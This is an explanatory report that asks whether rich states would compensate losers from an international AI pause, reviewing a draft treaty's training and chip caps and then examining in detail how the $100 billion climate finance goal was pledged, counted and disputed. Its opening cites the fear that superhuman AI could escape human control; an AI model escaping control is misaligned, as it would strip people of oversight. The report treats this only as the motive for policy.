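# Climate finance pledges as a guide to whether rich states would pay for an AI pause

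## What an AI pause fund would pay for, and how a pledge becomes money

An AI pause is an internationally agreed halt to, or cap on, training AI systems more capable than existing ones. Training is the long computation, run on thousands of specialised chips, that gives a model its abilities. A cap on training would leave most use of finished models, such as answering questions or writing code, unaffected. People who want a pause mostly fear that AI far more capable than humans could escape human control, and they think nobody yet knows how to prevent that.

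An AI pause fund would be an international fund that compensates countries that would lose from a pause. No such fund exists. It would need rich states to promise large sums to other countries and keep paying for years, through changes of government. The closest precedent is climate finance, which is money for cutting emissions or coping with climate change, provided mainly by developed countries to developing ones under the 1992 UN climate convention (UNFCCC). In 2009, developed countries set a goal of $100 billion a year. In 2024, they agreed to lead on a goal of $300 billion a year. They have also promised money to a separate fund for countries already hurt by climate disasters.

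### Who would lose

The losses are easiest to see in a detailed draft agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Their agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in a computation), about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The halt could last decades.

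Chip makers would be affected early. Under the draft, the coalition's governing council could cap the world's yearly output of AI chips at a level that replaces ageing ones and allows modest growth, and any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. The losses would be concentrated in very few places. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines those chips require, and two or three firms dominate the fast memory used with them. So some of the largest claims on an AI pause fund might come from rich economies, which does not fit well with a model of aid from rich countries to poor ones.

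Existing data centres could keep running old models under inspection, and many would presumably stay busy. But where the coalition's technical body could not verify what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. AI chips typically last only a few years, so even a short shutdown would cost owners much of the hardware's value.

A pause would also leave some countries dependent on others' models. A country without a strong model of its own could no longer train one, and would have to rent from American or Chinese firms or use models that anyone can download. Downloading is a better option than it may seem. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that took more computing to train than their limit allows, and developers have openly released many of them. It would be impractical to stop people using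 these, but the draft prohibits improving them with more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. A government that had hoped to build up its own AI industry would have a real grievance, though it would be hard to price.

Lost growth is probably the biggest item and certainly the vaguest. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up beneficial AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. A fund could check a claim for unsold chips against past sales, but a claim for lost growth would rest on a forecast of what an economy would have gained from systems that nobody has built. The claimant would have a strong incentive to overstate those gains.

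### What the proposals offer in return

The MIRI draft offers countries little financial compensation for joining. Members get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while countries that refuse to join may face economic sanctions. Only members may own large clusters of AI chips or the equipment to make them, and members are expected to refuse sales to outsiders by default. Scher and colleagues count the freedom to make and hold chips without interference from other states as a positive incentive to join. But this only lets a country that already owns chips continue part of what it did before, under inspection, and it is worth something to a country with hardly any chips only if the access turns out to be generous.

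The draft funds the bodies that would carry it out. Their regular budget comes from assessed contributions by the members of the governing council, at first only the United States and China. Members owe these contributions under an agreed scale, whereas a pledge is a promise the donor chooses to make. The articles on the coalition, training and chips don't set a sum for countries that lose out, name a payer or create a compensation fund. In the commentary on moving chips into monitored sites, Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property, provided that it pays the owners. A company in Texas whose chips the US government seized would therefore have a claim to compensation, but a government whose national AI plan had collapsed would have none under those articles.

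This partly reflects Scher and colleagues' expectation that other countries will sign once they understand the danger, and that the influence of the two leading powers would bring in most of those that hesitate. If they are right, a compensation fund would be a goodwill gesture. If many governments stay unconvinced, somebody will have to buy their consent or force it, and the draft covers coercion in much more detail than payment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

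A milder design would postpone payment. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review proposals made since 2023 and recommend a conditional treaty. Developers that use more than a set amount of training computation would face audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of AI Safety Institutes (government bodies that test AI systems) could pause a project if it judged the risks unacceptable. The review covers incentives, but its summary of the treaty doesn't include a sum, payer or fund.

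A conditional pause would also change what a fund had to do, because almost nobody loses anything until the institutes stop a project, and then the claims arrive at once. The fund would work like insurance, and donors would have to keep their promise to pay credible through years without claims. The number of countries that could ever claim depends on the compute threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review start regulating at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

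### Where governments stand

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reproduces both governments' wording, and neither text mentions a limit on training or money for third countries. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might achieve a system of incident notification but did not expect comprehensive AI governance.

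Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) described the rules as a new source of friction. Global Times is Chinese state media, but the rules are real, and they make a bargain over computing power look less likely.

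The G20, a wider group of large economies, looks no more promising. Its leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). A White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). Washington has also not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to a Reuters report cited in Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). The World Bank is an obvious place to keep a pause fund, but Bessent complains that climate work has drawn both institutions away from their main economic responsibilities.

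### How to read a pledge

Climate finance has taught recipients to ask what a pledge is worth at each stage between announcement and payment. The same question would apply if the politics changed and a rich state did promise money for an AI pause.

A minister announces a sum, usually at a summit, but the announcement is not binding. The donor then signs an agreement with the fund that fixes the amount and the timetable, often with a clause that makes each payment depend on a vote in parliament. The money counts as paid in when the fund receives it, sometimes as a promissory note that the fund can cash later. The fund's board then approves particular projects or payments. Finally, the fund disburses the money to the recipient, often in instalments and after the recipient has met conditions. Years can pass between the first step and the last, and journalists use "funding" for any of these steps.

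The stage tells a reader how far the money has travelled. Four further questions show what kind of money it is.

Is it a grant or a loan? The recipient keeps a grant and has to repay a loan. A concessional loan is one on easier terms than the market offers, with a lower interest rate or a longer time to repay, and so part of it is a gift. Economists call that part the grant equivalent:

grant equivalent = amount lent − present value of all repayments

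Present value here means what the future repayments are worth today, discounted at the interest rate the borrower would otherwise have paid. Suppose a country that would pay 7 percent on the market borrows $50 for ten years at 2 percent. It pays $1 a year in interest and repays the $50 at the end. At 7 percent those payments are worth about $32.40 today, so the grant equivalent is about $17.60. The result depends partly on the choice of comparison rate. At 5 percent, the same loan would have a grant equivalent of only about $11.60.

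A pledge can include both public and private money. Money "provided" is what a government gives or lends. Money "mobilised" is private investment that the government counts as drawn in by its own contribution, for instance because it guaranteed an investor against losses. However, the investor might have invested anyway.

Whether the money is new or relabelled is the hardest of the four questions to settle. The 1992 climate convention calls for "new and additional" money but does not define the phrase. The natural reading is money beyond what the donor would have given as aid anyway, and nobody can observe what that would have been.

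The timing of payments matters because a country that has to support laid-off workers this year gets much less help from money that arrives in three years.

Here is an invented pledge that involves all of these. In 2027 a rich state promises $100 by 2030 to a country that has closed a chip plant under an AI pause. The $100 consists of a $50 loan on the terms above, $30 in grants, and $20 of private investment that the state hopes to attract with a guarantee.

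| Stage | What happens | Left of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The minister promises $100 by 2030 | $100 |
| Signed | The agreement covers public money only, and no investor takes up the guarantee | $80 |
| Paid in | A new parliament cancels the last $10 of grants | $70 |
| Approved | The fund keeps $5 of the grants for its running costs, and the board approves the rest | $65 |
| Disbursed by 2030 | Half the loan and $10 of grants reach the country | $35 |
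| Disbursed by 2033 | The remainder arrives three years late | $65 |

The country receives $65, from the $50 loan and $15 in grants, and pays back $60 over the life of the loan. That leaves it $5 better off in cash, which understates the help, because it had the use of the $50 for ten years at a low rate. Counting the loan at its grant equivalent, the gift is $32.60. If the donor found $10 of the grants by cutting its aid to the same country's schools, only $22.60 of the gift is new.

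For compensation in particular, the grant equivalent matters more than the face value. A loan can suit a solar farm, which earns the money to repay it, but a closed chip plant earns nothing. A country that accepts a loan as compensation for the closure still bears the loss, as debt, unless it uses the money to build another business.

In the example, the minister can truthfully say that the state promised $100, the fund that it disbursed $65, and the recipient that it got less than $23 in new help. Much of the dispute over climate finance is about which of these numbers to use when judging whether a promise was kept.

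## The $100 billion goal and what was delivered

Rich countries made the $100 billion pledge at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009. Governments had decided two years earlier that this meeting would be the deadline for a new climate deal, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), and money for developing countries was one of the hardest points. In the last days, the United States and 24 other countries negotiated the Copenhagen Accord, a short text that included the pledge. According to *Copenhagen Accord*, an entry in the collaborative encyclopedia SourceWatch, Tuvalu, Sudan, Bolivia and Venezuela formally opposed the text, and the conference "noted" it instead of adopting it. The pledge therefore did not begin as a UN decision.

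### What the donors put their names to

In the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord*, developed countries "commit to a goal of mobilizing jointly" $100 billion a year by 2020. Because the goal was joint, no government had a share of its own that anyone could check. "Mobilizing" is looser than paying, because it lets donors count private investment too. The next sentence loosened the commitment further, with the money to come from "a wide variety of sources, public and private, bilateral and multilateral". Bilateral money goes directly from one government to another country, and multilateral money goes through institutions that many states own, such as the World Bank.

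The donors also tied the goal to "meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation", which mainly meant that developing countries were to cut emissions and let others verify the cuts. Nobody defined "meaningful", so a donor that wanted to pay less could always argue that developing countries had not done enough.

The same passage contains a smaller promise for the near term, of money "approaching USD 30 billion" for 2010 to 2012. Only that promise includes the words "new and additional". Scientific American's *Draft text of new "Copenhagen Accord"* shows that negotiators changed both sentences late on. In the draft, developed countries only "support" the $100 billion goal, so the final verb is stronger, though the goal was eleven years away. The promise due within three years became vaguer. The draft put it at a flat $30 billion and pointed to a list in an appendix, but the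 final sentence has "approaching" and no list.

A year later, in Cancún, the conference as a whole formally adopted the goal, though a conference decision does not bind states as a treaty does. Sterk, in *Global Climate*, dates the adoption of the Cancún Agreements to 11 December 2010. Later UNFCCC decisions cite paragraphs 97 to 101 of the main Cancún decision when they refer to the goal.

The 2015 Paris conference extended the goal. UNFCCC (2024), a draft decision from the Baku conference, repeats the Paris wording: developed countries "intend to continue their existing collective mobilization goal through 2025". "Intend" is weaker than "commit", and the extension kept the condition about mitigation and transparency. The parties also decided to set a new goal of at least $100 billion a year before 2025. They put these terms in a decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement and kept the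 dollar figure out of the binding treaty.

Nobody could tell from these texts how much each government owed. When donors together fell $17 billion short in 2020, no particular country was in breach, and there was no penalty or duty to make up the gap later. The texts also set no targets between the $30 billion period, which ended in 2012, and 2020. An AI pause fund with assessed contributions, like those that would pay for inspections under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would make clear what each government owed, but only if rich states accepted an assessment, which they have never done in climate finance.

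### How the OECD counts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has tracked the goal since 2015. It does so at the request of donor countries, which is worth knowing when reading its results, and recipients and aid groups dispute part of what it includes. It is still the only consistent yearly series that covers the whole goal. It has four components:

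- Bilateral public finance is what a donor's own aid agency or development bank gives or lends.
- Multilateral public finance is what development banks and climate funds give or lend, multiplied by the share that the OECD credits to developed countries.
- Export credits are loans, guarantees and insurance from a donor's export agency, mostly for renewable energy.
- Private finance mobilised is what the bilateral and multilateral money drew in from private investors.

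The multilateral share includes money that development banks borrow. A bank's member states pay in capital, and the bank uses it to borrow much more on financial markets, which it then lends. The OECD credits developed countries with a share of each bank's climate finance, based on how much of the bank's backing they provide. The methods chapter of the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* gives this share as 71.3 percent for the World Bank's main lending arm, 61.2 percent for the African Development Bank and 28.6 percent for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, in which China is the largest shareholder. Of the $71.3 billion in climate finance from development banks in 2024, the OECD credited $50.5 billion to developed countries. Donors therefore get credit for money that never came out of that year's budget. This is a sensible way to measure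 a bank's effort, but it would not carry over easily to compensation for an AI pause, because a bank can borrow to fund its lending only if its borrowers repay, and grants are not repaid.

The Paris Agreement does not define "developed country", so someone also has to decide which countries count. The OECD uses a list of 38 countries plus the European Union. Its list of developing countries includes South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, because the 1992 UN climate convention did not place them among the industrialised states. Taiwan is on neither list. An AI pause fund that used the same lists would treat South Korea, one of the main makers of memory chips, as a recipient and would leave out Taiwan, which might lose more from a pause than anyone else.

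### The yearly totals

The figures below are in billions of dollars. Those up to 2022 come from the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024). The split for the last two years comes from Argus Media's *Rich nations beat $100bn climate finance goal in 2023-4* (2026), a news report on the OECD's latest data.

| Year | Bilateral public | Multilateral public | Export credits | Private mobilised | Total |
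|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 22.5 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 52.4 |
| 2014 | 23.1 | 20.4 | 1.6 | 16.7 | 61.8 |
| 2015 | 25.9 | 16.2 | 2.5 | no figure | no figure |
| 2016 | 28.0 | 18.9 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 58.5 |
| 2017 | 27.0 | 27.1 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 71.6 |
| 2018 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 2.7 | 14.7 | 79.9 |
| 2019 | 28.7 | 34.7 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 80.4 |
| 2020 | 31.4 | 36.9 | 1.9 | 13.1 | 83.3 |
| 2021 | 34.5 | 38.7 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 89.6 |
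| 2022 | 41.0 | 50.6 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 115.9 |
| 2023 | 50.2 | 54.1 | 5.6 | 22.9 | 132.8 |
| 2024 | 43.9 | 57.7 | 4.6 | 30.5 | 136.7 |

The OECD changed how it measures private finance in 2015, so that year has a gap and the totals for 2013 and 2014 are not comparable with later ones. Rounding accounts for small mismatches in the rows.

Donors reached the goal in 2022, two years late. They missed it by $16.7 billion in 2020 and by $10.4 billion in 2021. In the OECD's press release on the 2022 figure, its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said that beating the goal by more than 15 percent "goes some way towards making up for the two year delay" (OECD, 2024). The totals for 2020 to 2022 add up to $288.8 billion, against a promised $300 billion, so the 2022 surplus made up a little over half of the earlier shortfall. By the end of 2023, donors were well ahead of the cumulative total promised.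 But they had promised a yearly amount, and money that arrived in 2023 was of limited use to a government that had counted on having it in its 2020 budget.

Multilateral institutions account for $38.8 billion of the $78.2 billion growth between 2016 and 2024, or about half. Private finance added $20.4 billion, and bilateral money, which depends most directly on annual budgets, added $15.9 billion.

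Most of the shortfall in 2020 was in private money. In 2016 Britain and Australia, on behalf of the developed countries, had published a "Roadmap" to the goal. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries, the Roadmap's main claim was that pledges made in 2015 alone would raise public finance to $67 billion in 2020. The actual figure, without export credits, was $68.4 billion, so governments had delivered the public money they said they would. To reach $100 billion, donors would have needed almost $30 billion from private investors, but they got $13.1 billion. Private finance did not pass $30 billion until 2024.

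This is probably the most encouraging result in the series on whether rich states keep their word. When individual governments and banks announced specific sums about five years ahead, the public total met the target. The weak part depended on other people's investment decisions. There are two reasons for caution. Donors based the projection on plans they already had, so it was a low bar, and more than half of the public money in 2020 came through multilateral institutions, mainly as loans. At the 2016 talks, the developing countries, led by the Philippines, were reluctant to give the Roadmap any legitimacy because nobody had asked for it.

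### The jump in 2022

The total rose by $26.3 billion, or 30 percent, in 2022, the largest yearly increase so far. Before the 2021 Glasgow conference, the OECD had projected from donors' own plans that they would reach $100 billion in 2023. They reached it in 2022, with a total that the OECD had not expected before 2025.

Development banks accounted for nearly half of the increase. Their climate finance, as credited to developed countries, rose from $34.3 billion to $46.9 billion in one year. Private finance rose by $7.5 billion and bilateral finance by $6.5 billion. Finance from the multilateral climate funds, which provide a larger share as grants, fell from $4.2 billion to $3.4 billion. The number of projects that multilateral lenders reported stayed about level, so the average project grew considerably. Between 2016 and 2022, loans made up close to 90 percent of the development banks'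 climate finance.

The OECD says that no single factor stands out at the aggregate level to explain the 52 percent rise in private climate finance. It suggests that more public money was available to attract investors and that this money had become somewhat better at attracting them. Private finance for development of every kind also rose by 27 percent that year, from $48 billion to $61 billion, so part of the increase in private climate finance may have had little to do with the climate goal.

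It is hard to attribute the jump to the missed goal in 2020 and 2021. Governments were under pressure at the time, but the largest part of the increase came from banks making bigger loans, and these figures cannot separate the effect of political embarrassment from the banks' ordinary business.

### Public money falls, private money rises

In 2024 the total rose by 3 percent, but public finance excluding export credits fell by 2.6 percent to $101.6 billion. The fall was entirely in bilateral finance, which dropped by $6.3 billion, or 12 percent, while multilateral finance grew by about $3.5 billion.

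Bilateral climate finance was $41.0 billion in 2022, $50.2 billion in 2023 and $43.9 billion in 2024. Raphael Jachnik, who led the OECD's report, told the news agency AFP that the 2024 fall partly reflected a return to normal after a sharp rise in 2023, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). The figures fit his account reasonably well, since bilateral finance in 2024 was still above its 2022 level. The OECD also attributes part of the 2023 increase to a limited number of large projects.

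The American environmental group NRDC is more worried, writing in *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) that the fall "may be evidence of development assistance cuts starting to impact climate finance". NRDC includes export credits, so its figures run from $109.9 billion to $106.2 billion. It also calls this the first fall ever, but the OECD's own table shows that public finance fell from $43.5 billion in 2014 to $42.1 billion in 2015. NRDC could still be right about the effect of aid cuts. The Trump administration took office in January 2025, so its halt to contributions to international climate funds cannot explain a fall in 2024, but other donors' budgets may already have been tightening.

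The figures are also slightly less certain than their decimal places would lead a reader to think. For 2023 and 2024 the OECD had no bilateral climate data for one provider, so it estimated the amounts from the climate-related tags on projects in that provider's general aid reports. It then compared the estimates with the provider's official statements and past record. The estimates are probably sound, but the size of the fall in bilateral finance depends partly on them.

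Private finance, by contrast, rose by $7.6 billion, or 33 percent, in 2024, after growing only 5 percent in 2023. According to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), development banks were the main driver. *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*, in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, puts the private money that the banks drew in at $14.3 billion in 2023 and $17.4 billion in 2024. That increase of $3.1 billion is about 40 percent of the total rise. Most private finance arrives through direct investment in companies, guarantees and syndicated loans, in which several lenders share one large loan. A few big infrastructure deals can change the yearly total substantially, so one strong year is a poor guide to the next.

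Total climate finance would have fallen in 2024 without the rise in private finance. Private money would be the least reliable source for an AI pause fund, because investors would earn no return from a closed chip plant.

### Who received the money

Most of the climate finance went to middle-income countries. Lower-middle-income countries received 39 percent of the total in 2023 and 2024, and low-income countries received 7 percent. Finance for low-income countries grew about fivefold between 2016 and 2022, to $11.1 billion, then fell to $8.4 billion in 2023 and recovered only to $9.6 billion in 2024. From 2022 to 2024, the total for all developing countries rose by more than $20 billion. Donors can therefore exceed a collective goal by a growing margin while giving the poorest countries less.

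Private investors largely avoid these countries. Between 2016 and 2024, low-income countries attracted 3 percent of the private finance that donors mobilised, while middle-income countries attracted 66 percent. Sehr Raheja of the Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi, told Down To Earth that private investment depends more on the chance of repayment than on need.

The figures are somewhat better for other groupings. The least developed countries, a UN category broader than the low-income group, received an average of $24.5 billion a year in 2023 and 2024. Small island states received $3.8 billion in each of those years. From 2016 to 2022, the islands received the most per person, at $96 a year, compared with $25 for all developing countries and $16 for the least developed. Asia received 39 percent of the total between 2016 and 2024, and Africa's share rose from 24 percent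 in 2016 to 31 percent in 2024.

In 2024, loans made up $68.5 billion, or 67 percent, of public climate finance, and grants $29.7 billion, or 29 percent. The mix also varied with the recipient country's income. Low-income countries got about 65 percent of their public finance as grants from 2016 to 2024, while upper-middle-income countries got 87 percent as loans in the years to 2022. About three quarters of the bilateral loans in the latest data were concessional. If only grants suit compensation well, the relevant figure for 2024 is nearer $30 billion than $137 billion, plus something for the gift element in concessional loans.

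Nearly two thirds of the 2024 total went to mitigation, where energy has been the largest sector. Adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of climate change with measures such as sea walls, better water supply and hardier crops, received $34.7 billion. Its share rose from 17 percent in 2016 to 34 percent in 2020, then fell to about a quarter. Sea walls seldom earn the money to repay a loan, and from 2016 to 2022 grants made up 38 percent of public finance for adaptation, against 15 percent for mitigation.

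In Glasgow in 2021, countries also set a target for adaptation, urging donors to at least double public adaptation finance from its 2019 level of $18.8 billion by 2025. In 2024 donors were still $5.8 billion short, and would have needed to increase this finance by 18 percent in a single year to meet the target.

### The wait for 2025

The goal expired at the end of 2025. The OECD says data for that year will not be available before 2027, when it plans to publish a final report. This delay is normal for the series. The OECD confirmed the 2022 result in May 2024 and published the 2024 figure in May 2026. Under the Paris Agreement's reporting rules the lag would be longer, at three to four years for bilateral money, so the OECD asked donors to send their figures early. When donors missed the goal in 2020 and 2021, recipients therefore had to wait to learn how much money had come, as well as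 for the money itself.

The 2025 total could well be lower. News Times' *Wealthy countries' climate finance hit record high in 2024, OECD says* (2026) notes that the figures may drop because Washington halted its contributions to international climate funds, where it already had large unpaid pledges. But the total would have to fall by more than $36.7 billion from 2024, or about 27 percent, to miss the goal. The multilateral climate funds provided only $3.4 billion in 2022, so halting contributions to them could not cause that large a drop. It would also take deep cuts in bilateral aid or a collapse in private finance.

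## The dispute over whether the $100 billion goal was met

Seventeen years after Copenhagen, governments still disagreed about whether developed countries had kept their promise. During COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, Review Nepal reported that the European Union, Canada, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the Environmental Integrity Group wanted the goal recognised as met, based on the totals for 2022 to 2024. The African Group, the Like-Minded Developing Countries (a bloc that includes China and India) and the Arab Group refused. The Environmental Integrity Group includes Mexico and South Korea, which the climate convention treats as developing countries, so the split was not exactly between payers and recipients.

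The argument in Antalya was mostly about lateness, but recipients have other objections. Most of the public money was lent, some of it may have been ordinary aid under a new name, and governments have never agreed on what counts as climate finance.

### Late money

The donors' arithmetic is sound. The table uses the OECD's yearly totals, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Total | Above or below $100 billion | Running balance |
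|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 83.3 | −16.7 | −16.7 |
| 2021 | 89.6 | −10.4 | −27.1 |
| 2022 | 115.9 | +15.9 | −11.2 |
| 2023 | 132.8 | +32.8 | +21.6 |
| 2024 | 136.7 | +36.7 | +58.3 |

From 2020 to 2024, donors provided and mobilised $558.3 billion against a promised $500 billion. They fell $27.1 billion short in the first two years and exceeded the goal by $85.4 billion in the next three. Charging them interest for the delay makes little difference, since at 7 percent a year the shortfalls would have grown to about $35 billion by 2024 and the surpluses to about $90 billion. The goal ran through 2025, so the full promise was $600 billion over six years, and donors would need only $41.7 billion in 2025 to meet it.

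But the promise was for a yearly amount, and the opposing blocs in Antalya argued that any judgement of overall compliance must include 2020 and 2021. Those were also the worst years of the pandemic, when many poorer governments had the least money of their own.

The running balance also adds all recipients together. A large loan for an Asian power grid in 2024 improves the balance without helping an African health ministry that received too little in 2020. The goal set no shares for recipients, so nobody can work out which countries donors have compensated for earlier shortfalls.

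Whether donors met the goal also depends on whether the total is adjusted for inflation, and from which year. At a meeting in Bonn in February 2026, Tamim Alothimin, the Saudi member of the UN climate convention's Standing Committee on Finance, asked the committee to assess the "true value" of the money after inflation and the higher cost of capital in developing countries. *UNFCCC’s Standing Committee on Finance deliberates on key climate finance reports* (Bomzan 2026), written for Third World Network, describes the exchange. US consumer prices rose by about 46 percent between 2009, when donors made the promise, and 2024, so the 2024 total was worth about $94 billion in 2009 dollars. On that basis donors have never met the goal. But prices rose by only about 21 percent between 2020, when the promise fell due, and 2024, so the same total was worth about $113 billion in 2020 dollars. The Copenhagen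 text does not adjust the $100 billion for inflation, which favours the donors. Recipients therefore have good reason to ask for indexing in any later promise that runs over a decade or more, including one to pay for an AI pause.

On timing alone, the donors missed the deadline and later made up the shortfall in aggregate. Both sides could have agreed to a statement saying so, and the fact that they did not suggests that the word "fulfilled" matters for reasons other than timing. If recipients recognised the goal as fulfilled on the OECD's figures, they would come close to accepting the OECD's way of counting, and would then find it harder to contest the same methods under the next goal.

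The Antalya conference ended without an overall declaration that could have settled the point. Negotiators ran almost 50 hours past the scheduled close, but neither of the two proposed cover decisions (general political texts that sum up a conference) won consensus, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The immediate cause was a fight over fossil fuels, though finance was one of the deepest divisions.

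Governments did adopt 46 narrower decisions. On finance, they agreed how to run a two-year work programme in 2027 and 2028, as Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reported. In Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026), the Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi think tank, calls that result largely procedural. An earlier draft ran to 11 pages and had 123 sets of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Carbon Brief's *NEW* (2026) describes the two-page text that replaced it. The presidency had removed developing countries' proposal for "burden sharing", meaning an agreed division of the bill among developed countries, and developed countries' proposal that richer developing countries also pay.

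The dispute over the $100 billion goal will continue for a few more years. The OECD's final figures are due in 2027. The UN finance committee must report on progress towards the goal every two years, and according to UNFCCC's *Report on progress towards achieving the goal of mobilizing jointly USD 100*, its last report is due for COP33 in 2028, eight years after the 2020 deadline.

### Loans at face value

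The OECD counts a loan at the full amount lent, so $100 million that a country must repay with interest counts as much as a $100 million grant. In 2022, the first year donors reached the goal, loans made up 70 percent of the $91.6 billion in public finance and grants 28 percent, according to Down To Earth's *Rich nations finally delivered on $100 billion climate finance pledge in 2022*. That is about $64 billion in loans and $26 billion in grants. Governments' own agencies lent 57 percent of their money. Even the multilateral climate funds, the most generous channel, lent 39 percent of theirs.

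Diann Black-Layne, who represents Antigua and Barbuda on the UN committee, told the Bonn meeting that much of the funding for small island states comes as loans. She said this was devastating because they cannot borrow any more, and she wanted the committee's report to be "rigorously honest" about it. Namibia's member, Petrus Muteyauli, said his country would not count any loans as climate finance in its own report to the UN. The same loan can therefore count as climate finance in a donor's report but not in the recipient's.

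The best-known recount comes from the charity Oxfam. In Alothimin's account to the committee, Oxfam found that developed countries had mobilised only about $25 billion in 2022. He concluded that they should raise their grants and cheap loans by about $75 billion. The OECD counted about $26 billion in grants alone that year, so if the loans contained any gift, a total of $25 billion must leave out some grants too, for instance because a project was only partly related to climate. His $75 billion gap also assumes that donors owed $100 billion in gifts, when the goal covered private money too.

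An example shows the difference between counting a loan at face value and counting its grant equivalent (the part of a loan that is a gift). Suppose a donor lends $100 million for 20 years at 2 percent interest, and the borrower repays $5 million of the principal each year. The first year's payment is $7 million, including $2 million of interest. Interest falls as the debt is repaid, so the last payment is $5.1 million, and the borrower pays $121 million in all.

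The size of the gift depends on the discount rate. Since 2018 the OECD has counted government loans in its ordinary aid statistics by grant equivalent, using discount rates of 9 percent for low-income countries and 6 percent for upper-middle-income ones. At 9 percent the payments are worth $57.7 million today, so the gift is $42.3 million. At 6 percent they are worth $71.6 million, so the gift is $28.4 million.

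| Loan of $100 million over 20 years | Counted at face value | Gift, discounting at 6 percent | Gift, discounting at 9 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest of 2 percent | $100 million | $28.4 million | $42.3 million |
| Interest of 5 percent | $100 million | $7.1 million | $24.2 million |

If a government makes the cheaper loan to an upper-middle-income country, the OECD counts the same loan as $28.4 million of aid and $100 million of climate finance. For a low-income country, the OECD counts a loan as aid only if at least 45 percent of it is a gift, so this loan would add nothing to the aid figures. Recipients can reasonably ask why the OECD doesn't also use the stricter aid method for climate finance.

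There are serious arguments for counting loans at face value. The Copenhagen goal was to mobilise money, and a $100 million solar farm needs the whole sum up front however its owner pays it back. Some governments could not borrow for 20 years on the market at any interest rate, so a development bank's loan may be worth more to them than a calculation based on interest rates implies. Grant equivalents also rise with the discount rate, which is higher for borrowers with worse credit, so a debt crisis in the recipient country would make the same loan look more generous.

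These replies justify reporting face value as a measure of investment, but do much less to justify it as a measure of what donors gave up, which is how politicians tend to present the total. *COP31's failure*, an opinion piece in the Indian business newspaper *Mint*, likewise argues that mobilising capital is not the same as providing support, because commercial loans, cheap loans and grants put different costs and risks on the recipient. Concessional lending by individual governments has also declined, Sehr Raheja of the Centre for Science and Environment told *Down To Earth*.

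### Aid under another name

Harjeet Singh, a climate activist, said much of the 2022 total was intertwined with existing aid. Whether this breaks the promise depends on which text one reads.

The 1992 convention calls for "new and additional" money, but the Copenhagen sentence that sets the $100 billion goal does not. Donors can therefore say they never promised to keep the $100 billion separate from aid. Recipients can say the goal was a way of carrying out the convention and is subject to its terms. The donors' reading seems to fit the sentence better, but the recipients' seems closer to the goal's purpose.

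Even a donor that accepted the duty would need a baseline, a figure for what it would have given anyway, and the amount that counts as new depends heavily on the baseline chosen. In a hypothetical example, a country had a national income of $800 billion in 2009 and gave $4 billion in aid, including $0.2 billion for climate. In 2024 its income was $1,000 billion and it gave $5 billion in aid, including $1.5 billion for climate.

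| Baseline for "new" money | Counted as new in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Aid above 0.7 percent of national income, the UN's long-standing target | $0 |
| Aid above the 2009 share of national income (0.5 percent) | $0 |
| Aid above the 2009 amount | $1.0 billion |
| Climate finance above the 2009 amount | $1.3 billion |
| All climate finance committed this year | $1.5 billion |

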